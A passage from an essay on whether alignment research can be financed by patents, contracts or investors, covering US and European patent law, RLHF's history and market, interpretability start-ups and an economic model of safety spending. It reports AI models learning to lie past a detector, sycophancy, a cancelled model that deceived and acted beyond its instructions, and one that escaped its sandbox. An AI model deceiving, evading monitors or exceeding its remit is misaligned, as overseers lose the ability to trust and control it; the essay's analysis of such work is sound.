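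Some companies have tried selling claims on individual projects instead. Times Higher Education's *Crowdfunding firms seek to ‘democratise’ science* (2022) describes Molecule, a Swiss-German company that lets investors, including individuals using blockchain technology, buy a stake in university researchers' intellectual property. Molecule gave a University of Copenhagen laboratory $250,000 to test whether existing drugs could help people age more healthily. Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, who leads the laboratory, said such investors might support riskier ideas than traditional funders do.

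The university's licensing office worried that a thousand people would have a claim on the research, though it eventually agreed to a contract. Lisa Ericsson, who runs the equivalent office at a Swedish university, warned that if one company owned all the rights, researchers might need its permission to continue their own work. That would be a serious problem for alignment research, where other scientists need to check a method before anyone relies on it.

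Investors can also own the organisation that does the research. Some charities fund "focused research organisations", non-profit teams that spend perhaps $20 million to $100 million over five years on one scientific problem. *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* (Wagen, 2023) jokingly proposes a smaller version that would raise about $10 million from venture capitalists, which is just a start-up. Its serious point is that much university research isn't very basic, and companies could do it at a profit.

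A start-up can earn money from consulting, software or a sale to a larger company, so its investors don't depend on a patent lasting until someone else builds a product. But as Wagen acknowledges, the research has to make money within a reasonable time. A company that sells tests for today's models might do that, but a team studying how to supervise models that don't exist yet probably would not, unless it also had something to sell in the meantime.

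## Whether alignment methods can be patented and licensed

Suppose a small laboratory finds a training method that makes language models less deceptive. During training, a detector uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer is to be a lie, and the training procedure gives suspect answers a lower score. An investor funded the research in return for the patent and now wants royalties from five developers. To collect them, the investor needs a patent that holds up in court, evidence that a developer uses the method, and a developer for whom paying is cheaper than switching to an alternative.

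### What the law lets a laboratory own

American courts don't allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas. The laboratory therefore probably can't own its discovery that deception leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's activity, although Ruffini wanted scientists to have claims to such discoveries. It has to patent a particular way of using the discovery instead.

The Supreme Court set the current test in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about a computerised middleman that made sure both sides of a financial trade could pay. A court first asks whether the patent is really about an excluded concept, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the court asks whether the patent adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than the idea itself. Running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not count as an inventive concept.

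In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, considered for the first time how this test applies to machine learning, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and draw up "network maps", which determine what television stations show in different places. It argued that it trained its models to produce customised algorithms that updated schedules in real time. Sterne Kessler's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* explains that the trial court found only well-known techniques described in broad terms, and that the Federal Circuit agreed. The ruling covers patents that apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps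 Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The US patent office then became more generous. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to teach a model a second task without making it forget the first. The method measures how much each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, matters to the first task. The office's appeal board called this an abstract idea, but in September 2025 a panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overruled it in *Ex parte Desjardins*. According to Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math*, the panel reasoned that the mathematics improved how the model itself operates. The office made the decision binding on its staff in November and added it to the examiners' manual in December. In *New Eyes on AI*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says DeepMind's main claim looks like a carefully built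 test case.

A laboratory could use this precedent. Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which can weaken the effects of that training. A method that prevented this would closely resemble DeepMind's.

But the patent office can't bind the courts, and a developer that doesn't want to pay can ask a court to cancel the patent. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) warned of a possible conflict with the Federal Circuit, and the court remained strict in July 2026, when it ruled against two patents on using neural networks to assess dental photographs. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, which the court considered a normal part of machine learning, according to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*. The patents also listed ready-made networks from Google and Microsoft that would work, which made it hard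 to argue that the network was inventive. The ruling doesn't bind later panels. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

The laboratory's chances therefore depend on the wording of its claims, the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what it covers:

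| What the laboratory might claim | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|
| The fact that deception leaves a pattern in a model's activity | Not eligible |
| Using a standard classifier to spot lies in customer-service chats | Probably not eligible, as in *Recentive* |
| Training a model to deceive less, by any means | Probably not eligible, because it claims a result and no method |
| A specified detector, signal and penalty that change how the model learns | Probably eligible at the patent office, less certain in court |

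European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, but the European Patent Office accepts AI methods that serve a technical purpose. Its guidelines give the example of a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor. Under the same guidelines, sorting documents by their text alone doesn't qualify because its purpose is linguistic. A method that makes a chatbot's answers more truthful could run into the same objection, while one that stops a robot's controller from misreporting its sensor readings would have a better chance.

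### Whether the method is new, and who invented it

To be patented, an eligible method must also be new and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. DeepMind won on eligibility but didn't get its patent, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the method was obvious (Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*).

Anything published before a patent application is filed counts against the application, and alignment researchers tend to publish quickly. American law gives inventors a year to file after their own publication. Europe has almost no such grace period, so a laboratory that files a day after posting its paper has usually lost its European rights. The laboratory can avoid this cheaply by filing a provisional American application before it publishes, which preserves its filing date for a year.

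A new patent cannot cover methods that other researchers have already published, including the original form of RLHF. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave had already used a lie detector in training language models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Some of their models became more honest, and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. The imagined laboratory could claim only what its own method adds, such as a way to stop models from learning to evade the detector.

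The patent must also name a human inventor. The Federal Circuit ruled this in 2022, rejecting the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to list an AI system as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. Courts in Britain and the European Patent Office's board of appeal reached the same result. The American patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person had a definite idea of the complete invention in mind.

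A researcher who designs the detector and has a model write the code would clearly qualify as an inventor. One who asks a model for 50 ways to reduce deception, has it test them all and picks the winner may not have conceived anything. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The share of inventions without a human inventor may be different, because leading a piece of work is different from conceiving an invention, and much research produces nothing anyone would patent. But the increase since February means the problem is growing quickly.

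Using AI also leaves better evidence of where an idea came from, because a laboratory's AI system may keep a full transcript, while human colleagues rarely record who suggested what. A developer fighting the patent could demand those transcripts, and if they showed that the model had generated the whole method, the patent could be invalidated. An investor would need laboratories to document the human contribution from the start.

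### Catching a developer that uses it

The owner of a patented training method would struggle to detect unlicensed use, because the method isn't visible in the finished model. Customers see only the model's answers, and an honest answer could result from the patented method, another method, better data or luck. Even if a developer releases the model's parameters, these are billions of numbers, and outsiders can seldom tell from them which procedure was used. Physical inventions are easier to check. A drug company can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, and anyone could see a Cottrell precipitator on a smelter's chimney.

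The investor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as research papers, job advertisements, former employees or the reports that developers publish with new models. An American court can order a developer to hand over its training records, but only after the investor has presented enough facts to make the accusation plausible. The less a developer publishes about its training, the safer it is from such a lawsuit, so royalties would give developers another reason to keep their safety methods secret.

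A developer could also train the model abroad to avoid the patent. An American patent on a method covers only its use in the United States, with an exception for importing products made abroad by that method. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a case about a patented drug-screening method, the Federal Circuit held that the exception covers manufactured goods and not information. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a court might well treat it as information. The investor could apply for patents in other countries, but would pay fees and lawyers in each.

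Methods that work while a customer is using the model are somewhat easier to detect. For example, a monitor that blocks certain answers may block them in a recognisable pattern. But the monitor runs on the developer's computers, and a different monitor could block the same answers.

### Designing around it and going to court

Developers can avoid a royalty by changing the method. A patent normally covers only methods that include every element of a claim, or a close equivalent of each element. If the claim describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity, a rival could instead use a second model to check the first one's answers.

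Alternatives to an alignment method can appear quickly. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a reward model. Someone who owned a patent on the two-stage version in 2022 would have faced a free substitute within about a year.

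The rules on patent eligibility make it harder to stop developers from working around a patent. The law firm Sterne Kessler recommends writing claims like those in *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), which covered software that matches animated characters' lips to their speech. The claims set out exact rules linking the shape of the face to sequences of sounds, and the court upheld them partly because other animators could still use different rules. A laboratory that claims a specific mechanism is more likely to keep its patent, but it also shows developers exactly what to avoid.

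The ease of switching also limits what a court would award. A patent holder who wins an infringement case in the United States is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty, which courts usually estimate by imagining what the two sides would have agreed to just before the infringement began. If switching to an equally good method would have cost a developer $2 million in engineering and computing, it would have had little reason to agree to pay more than that, even if the method prevents billions of dollars' worth of harm to other people. The investor can't claim lost profits either, because it has no product whose sales the developer could have taken.

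At $2 million each, the five developers would pay $10 million, about a third of the $31 million that the alignment fund described earlier would need from each success. If the investor could prove that only two of the developers used the method, and had an even chance of defending the patent, the expected income would fall to $2 million. Lawyers' fees for a full patent trial can cost more than that. These figures are illustrative, and a method that developers couldn't replace would be worth far more.

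A higher figure would be hard to support with evidence, because courts often look at what others have paid for similar rights and few licences for alignment methods exist. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit threw out a $20 million award in a thermostat patent case because EcoFactor's earlier licences did not support the royalty rate its expert had presented.

A patent owner's best bargaining tool used to be an injunction, a court order to stop using the invention. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts have weighed several factors before granting one, including the public interest and whether money would be enough. An investor who only wants royalties would probably be refused, because money would be enough and few judges would order a company to stop using a method that makes its AI less deceptive. A developer could therefore use the method without a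 license, wait to be sued, and risk little more than the royalty it would have paid anyway, although a court can triple the damages for deliberate infringement.

### What developers do with their own patents

Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years, according to data from the company IFI Claims in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). IFI's categories, such as generative and agentic AI, combine safety work with other work, and no published count appears to list alignment methods separately.

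The leading AI developers differ greatly in how much they patent. In 2025 Google filed 671 US applications for AI patents and Microsoft 585, while OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven. Axios reports that DeepSeek and xAI filed none. Applications usually stay secret for about 18 months, so these counts may be incomplete. PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, found that Anthropic owned about 17 patent families (sets of patents on the same invention in different countries) and had bought nearly all of them. The one Anthropic developed itself covers an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic patent their products but not the underlying science. If so, two of the companies that do the most alignment research don't think it is worth patenting.

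Two older surveys help to explain why. Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 American industries to rate ways of profiting from an invention from 1 to 7. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked nearly 1,500 manufacturers' laboratories what share of their inventions each method had protected effectively. Richard Nelson, the author of the 1959 paper on basic research, worked on both. Training methods are closest to what the surveys call processes:

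| Protection for a new process | Average rating, Levin and colleagues | Share protected effectively, Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3.5 | 23% |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.1 | 38% |

Patents did better for products, at 35% in the later survey, and better still for drugs and medical equipment. The most common reasons for not patenting included that rivals could easily invent around a patent and that the application would disclose information to them. Only 28% of the firms that patented products said they wanted licence income, while most wanted to stop copying or block competitors.

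These surveys are old and cover manufacturers, but a secret training process is an extreme case of what they describe. Their findings are especially discouraging for an outside investor. A developer can profit from secrecy and from being first because it sells a model, but an investor who sells nothing has only the patent, which the managers rated lowest.

### Pledges and shared licences

In October 2024 OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the promise holds as long as the other party doesn't threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that these exceptions are so broad that little of the promise is left. A competitor that wins customers from OpenAI,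 for example, could arguably be harming it. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thinks it is unclear whether the promise has any legal force (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*).

The pledge covers only OpenAI's own patents, so it wouldn't stop an investor from charging OpenAI royalties. But a laboratory that asked OpenAI for royalties would lose whatever protection the pledge gives, and if the laboratory trains its own models, OpenAI could sue it in return. A fund that only owns patents doesn't face that risk, because it makes nothing that could infringe.

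A larger arrangement followed in April 2026, when Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Members let each other use their patents on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots) and supporting software. This includes patents on training, but not on hardware, user applications or specialised uses. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that each member pays $25,000 a year and no royalties. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not among the nine members at the time.

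Scherer writes that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but that number is probably too high. An article in the trade publication ip fray, *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, describes the 33,000 as patents the members have acquired or filed since 2019, without limiting them to AI. By Scherer's own figures, only about 4% of IBM's patents would qualify for sharing, and IBM holds 60% of all the patents that would qualify.

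SAIL would make the imagined investor's position worse. If the laboratory joined, or sold its patent to a member, all the other members could use the method for free. Three of the most likely customers, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, are also used to paying each other nothing for training methods. SAIL's founders also want to protect members from firms that buy patents in order to sue, and they expect such firms to become more common. A fund that collected royalties on safety research and made no products would look much like one of them.

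But membership doesn't cover patents held by outsiders, which CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) says companies still have to consider separately. CMS also thinks European standards for AI could eventually lead to patents that every company following a standard must license. If such a patent covered a safety method, its investors wouldn't have to worry about rivals designing around it.

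### Selling the idea by contract

The laboratory could skip the patent and sell its method directly to a developer. But a buyer who has seen enough of an idea to judge it no longer needs to pay for it, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox. If the laboratory explains that its method penalises answers when a certain signal appears in a certain part of the model, the developer's engineers may need only a few days to try the method.

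A patent application solves much of this problem, because the laboratory can then explain the method and still have a claim to it. Without an application, the laboratory could ask the developer to sign a confidentiality agreement before describing the method. Large companies often refuse to sign these agreements, because their own staff may already be working on the same idea and signing would expose them to a lawsuit.

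James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994) that an inventor with no property right can still sometimes get paid. The inventor reveals the idea to one company and then threatens to reveal it to a competitor. The company pays to keep the idea to itself if being the only user is worth more than sharing the market. This works for an idea that gives a company an advantage, but with a safety method, one developer would be paying to keep it from the others.

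The laboratory could instead demonstrate the results and keep the method secret. It could train a copy of an openly available model and let the developer test it for deception. However, Cundy and Gleave's experiments suggest that good results might be misleading, because a model can learn to lie in ways that a detector misses. The developer would want to know how the training worked before trusting the results, which brings back Arrow's paradox. A method that makes a model cheaper to run is much easier to sell by demonstration, because the buyer can measure the cost.

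Another way is to agree on the price before the research is done. A developer might promise $20 million for any method that halves deception on a set of tests without making the model noticeably worse at other tasks. An independent evaluator would keep the tests secret and decide whether the method passed. Nobody has to value an unknown idea, and the contract works whether or not the method is patentable, new or the work of a human inventor. But if the tests measure deception badly, the developer could pay for a method that passes them without making the model less deceptive.

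Contracts can also last longer than patents. American courts don't enforce royalties on a patent after it expires, but in 1959 a federal court ruled that the makers of Listerine still had to pay for its formula under an agreement from the 1880s, even though the formula had become public. The company had agreed to pay for as long as it made the product. An alignment laboratory could ask for similar terms, but they would bind only the developer that signs. Another developer that works out the method independently or reads about it in a paper owes nothing.

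Interest in pricing research extends beyond safety. Wang (2026), in *Put a price on research breakthroughs*, argues that a price would benefit leading AI companies, investors and "neolabs", start-ups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and are usually founded by researchers from leading AI companies or universities. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 neolabs, which together raised $40 billion over three years. Radical Ventures invests in AI companies and so has a reason to be enthusiastic, but the total shows that investors will put large sums into AI research in return for shares in the company, without a royalty on each discovery.

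A developer can also hire the people who had the idea, as Anthropic did in 2025 with the team from Humanloop, a start-up that made tools for testing AI applications. The developer gets the researchers' tacit knowledge as well as their methods, and doesn't have to value any single idea. The start-up's investors profit only if the developer also pays for the company.

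## Which alignment research earns money

RLHF is the most encouraging example for anyone who hopes to profit from alignment research. It began as a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula, and within six years developers had used it to turn language models into products with over 100 million users.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and a formula called a reward function scores the results. Some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like what they wanted. A reward model trained on these choices then replaced the formula. The robot learned to do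 backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. GPT-3, its main model in 2020, had learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. The extra training needed less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

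Other methods soon joined RLHF. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" (2022) replaced many of the human judgements with those of a model that follows written principles, and direct preference optimisation followed in 2023. Developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that made it confident in this approach. Developers still use people's preferences, too. In September 2026 Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes its models' training materials, described preference training as a key step in developing a language model.

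### What the inventors could have charged

The largest gains from RLHF went to users and to the companies that sell the models. Some of the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper also did well, but as employees and founders. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, for example, later helped found Anthropic. Companies that supply human judgements also profited. Scale AI, which pays people to label data and compare answers, sold a 49% stake to Meta for about $14.3 billion in 2025, although Meta also wanted to hire Scale AI's chief executive.

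This fits the economist David Teece's argument in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an idea is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. For RLHF these were large models, computing power, customers and a workforce to compare answers, none of which the 2017 paper provided.

Suppose the inventors of RLHF had obtained a valid patent in 2017, lasting until 2037. At first they could have charged a high price. If people prefer a small model trained with RLHF to one a hundred times its size, a developer can serve them at a fraction of the cost, and the inventors can charge the developer up to the amount saved.

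But a developer could get part of the improvement without RLHF, by training a model on good answers that people have written. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that ChatGPT would probably have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues instead. If so, the licence was worth only the difference between the two methods, which may have been small.

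The timing was also bad for a royalty, because the patent would have been hardest to avoid when sales were smallest. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million, so a 1% royalty would have brought in $280,000. Direct preference optimisation, a free substitute, appeared six months after ChatGPT. By the time 1% of Anthropic's revenue came to $170 million a quarter, developers had several alternatives.

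Some people in the field doubt that RLHF still counted as alignment research once companies used it to sell products. They argue that it made chatbots popular, which brought in investment and sped up the race to build more powerful systems. Christiano thought the speed-up was modest, and that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study its failures.

RLHF makes models do more of what users intend, so it fits the definition of alignment whether or not anyone profits. But it also trains models to win approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sales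 therefore support alignment research best where customers can tell a good answer from a bad one, but many of the problems that worry experts most involve cases where they can't.

### When an alignment failure delays a product

Developers now have a more direct reason to pay for alignment research. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model was too deceptive by OpenAI's standards and was willing to do more than it was asked without checking back. These are serious faults in a product meant to work alone. The model was to handle more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*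 (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

OpenAI had already slowed down in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links this to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

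Costs like these can be used to estimate what alignment research is worth to a developer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a month's delay costs a developer $300 million in profit, and that a new method has a one in five chance of preventing it. The method is then worth up to $60 million to that developer, about twice the $31 million that the alignment fund described earlier would need from each success. Or suppose the developer spends $1 billion a year on computing that it has to monitor, and monitoring adds 20% to that cost. A method that halved the overhead would save $100 million a year. The second method would be easier to sell because the developer could see the saving in its bills, while nobody can be sure how long a delay would have lasted.

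However, the developer decides how strict its own tests are. It will never pay more to pass a test than it would lose by relaxing the test, and it may be tempted to relax the test if it has fallen behind its rivals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If governments enforced this requirement, relaxing the tests would be harder. Researchers inside the company also have a big advantage, since they can study the faulty model months before outsiders see it.

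### What investors have bought

Private investors have already put money into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The best-known company, Goodfire, is a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic (Dataconomy, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes a second round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Investors in that round included Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

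Goodfire sells software that looks for faults in a model during training and monitors it in use. The company says it halved a model's false statements in one recent project. One of its first customers, Prima Mente, had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which the scientific literature had not connected with the disease.

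Prima Mente paid for help with a medical model, and Goodfire announced other collaborations in 2025 on genomic medicine and materials science. It is working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to find new signs of disease inside models trained on DNA. The same techniques may help researchers find deception in a chatbot, but a company that earns its revenue from medicine will tend to improve them for medicine.

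Developers are interested too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A sale at $5 billion would have given February's investors about four times their money in less than a year.

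One such sale could also pay for many failed projects. The pool of 150 small alignment projects described earlier would cost $90 million. If one of them grew into a company that sold for $5 billion and the fund still owned a tenth of it, the fund would receive $500 million, more than five times what it had spent. The fund wouldn't need a patent on any method, or proof that a developer had used one. But OpenAI only explored the purchase. Goodfire is also the most successful company of its kind, so it's a poor guide to what a typical project would earn.

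The deal would also have raised a question about Goodfire's independence. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside groups assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which will matter for Goodfire because OpenAI has considered buying it and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, has invested in it.

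Companies that test models have raised money as well. Irregular, which checks whether models can carry out cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. LMArena, which ranks models by how much people like their answers, was earning at a rate of about $30 million a year by the end of 2025, a few months after it started charging for evaluations.

Filters against misuse have the most conventional market. Large security and networking companies bought several start-ups in 2025:

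| Start-up | Buyer | Price | What it sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Filters and simulated attacks for companies' AI systems |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | about $250 million, reportedly | Controls on what staff and AI tools can share |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | about $260 million, reportedly | Protection against malicious instructions to AI systems |

The three prices add up to nearly twice what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, though they were for whole businesses and mostly not for research. The start-ups' customers are ordinary companies that worry about leaked data and hijacked software. These companies already buy protection against both, so the start-ups could sell them a new product within an existing budget.

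### Which kinds of work have a buyer

These deals suggest how the rest of alignment and safety research would fare with investors:

| Kind of work | Who would pay | What the buyer gets | How an investor could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability for today's users | Developers and companies that use AI | Fewer errors and unwanted actions | Software sales, or sale of the company |
| Filters against misuse | Companies that use AI | Fewer leaks and attacks | The same |
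| Testing | Developers, large customers, governments | Evidence that a model is good enough to use | Fees for each test |
| Interpretability | Developers and scientific companies | Explanations of faults, or new scientific findings | Mostly sale of the company |
| Methods for systems more capable than today's | A few developers, perhaps later | A way to supervise systems that people can't check | Little until the need is urgent |
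| Theory | Almost nobody | General understanding | Hardly at all |

Theoretical research earns the least, for the reasons Arrow gave. A proof showing when an AI system would let people switch it off could influence everything developers build later and still earn its funders nothing.

Work on more capable systems is harder to rank because its commercial value rises as AI improves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong model did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have. This research had no obvious customer. Studies of deception in AI systems seemed equally far from commercial use a few years ago, but their results have now stopped a major product from going on sale. An investor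 who funds such work early could do well, but would have to guess which problem will become urgent and stay in business until it does.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or no papers on three subjects: how several AI systems behave together, how to build systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. They doubted that developers would gain much more reason to study these subjects.

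Research on model organisms may have had more commercial value than Delaney, Guest and Williams predicted, because it helps developers check their own tests. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), for example, describes a model that researchers trained to have a secret goal. Three of the four teams that tried to find the goal succeeded.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They published less about problems that arise afterwards, such as biased decisions, addictive features or false statements in medicine and finance.

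Both studies count published papers, and a company has most reason to keep a result secret when it improves the product. Developers may therefore have unpublished work on reducing false statements, which annoy their customers every day. The gaps are better evidence of neglect in subjects like multi-agent safety, where secrecy would bring a developer little profit.

### A model of who pays for safety

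Many companies buy access to a developer's model and build their own products on it, so a safety improvement can benefit both the companies and the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much each would spend on safety. In the paper's example, several travel agencies use the same language model in their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would harm the agency.

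The provider moves first and decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access to the model and decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the agency's own. The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* determines how much accidents add to it. The exponent *β* determines how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the provider's general data helps an agency less than data about its own business does.

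Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With ten agencies whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, each agency aims for twice as much safety data as would be best for their joint profit. This benefits customers by lowering prices. The agencies' target is only about 3% above the level that is best for profits and customers together, as Tsoy measures them.

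The provider, by contrast, collects too little data. Its data helps all ten agencies at once, but each agency negotiates separately and pays for only part of its own benefit. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, *ρ* is 0.5, and data costs everyone the same. The provider then collects 6.25 units of data, when 25 would be best for the industry.

If the agencies also collect data, they make up for the provider's underinvestment and the chatbots are just as safe. In this example, the provider's smaller effort leaves each agency 2.5 units short, so together the agencies collect another 25 units to replace 18.75 that the provider could have supplied, and the industry wastes 6.25 units. If the agencies collect nothing themselves, which can happen when there are many of them, any underinvestment by the provider makes every chatbot less safe.

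An outside laboratory would be in a weaker position than the provider. If the provider captures half of what an improvement is worth to its customers, and the laboratory gets half of that, the laboratory's investors collect 25% of the improvement's value. Investors in a project with the cost, odds and delay of the cancer drug need about 33% to break even.

Tsoy's results depend on the assumptions that there is one provider, that the agencies are identical, and that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that more data always makes a model safer, which isn't true of a model that learns to hide its faults. In the main version, the agencies bear all the losses from accidents, whereas OpenAI also sells directly to the public and delayed a product because of its own tests. The measure of welfare leaves out harm to customers, which Tsoy considers separately.

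Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks from the model. It explains why companies pay to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, but gives no reason to expect them to pay for protection against a disaster whose victims are mostly not their customers.

### What profit-seeking money would select

An investor choosing between alignment projects would want results that customers can see and measure, which usually means better scores on some test. That would be fine if the tests measured safety, which Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues checked in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that a single number per model summarised about three-quarters of the variation between models. They then compared this measure of general ability with the models' scores on safety tests.

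Many safety scores mostly rose with general ability. Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model in the usual way and present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Some measures of bias, and of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had little connection with ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were clearly more dangerous.

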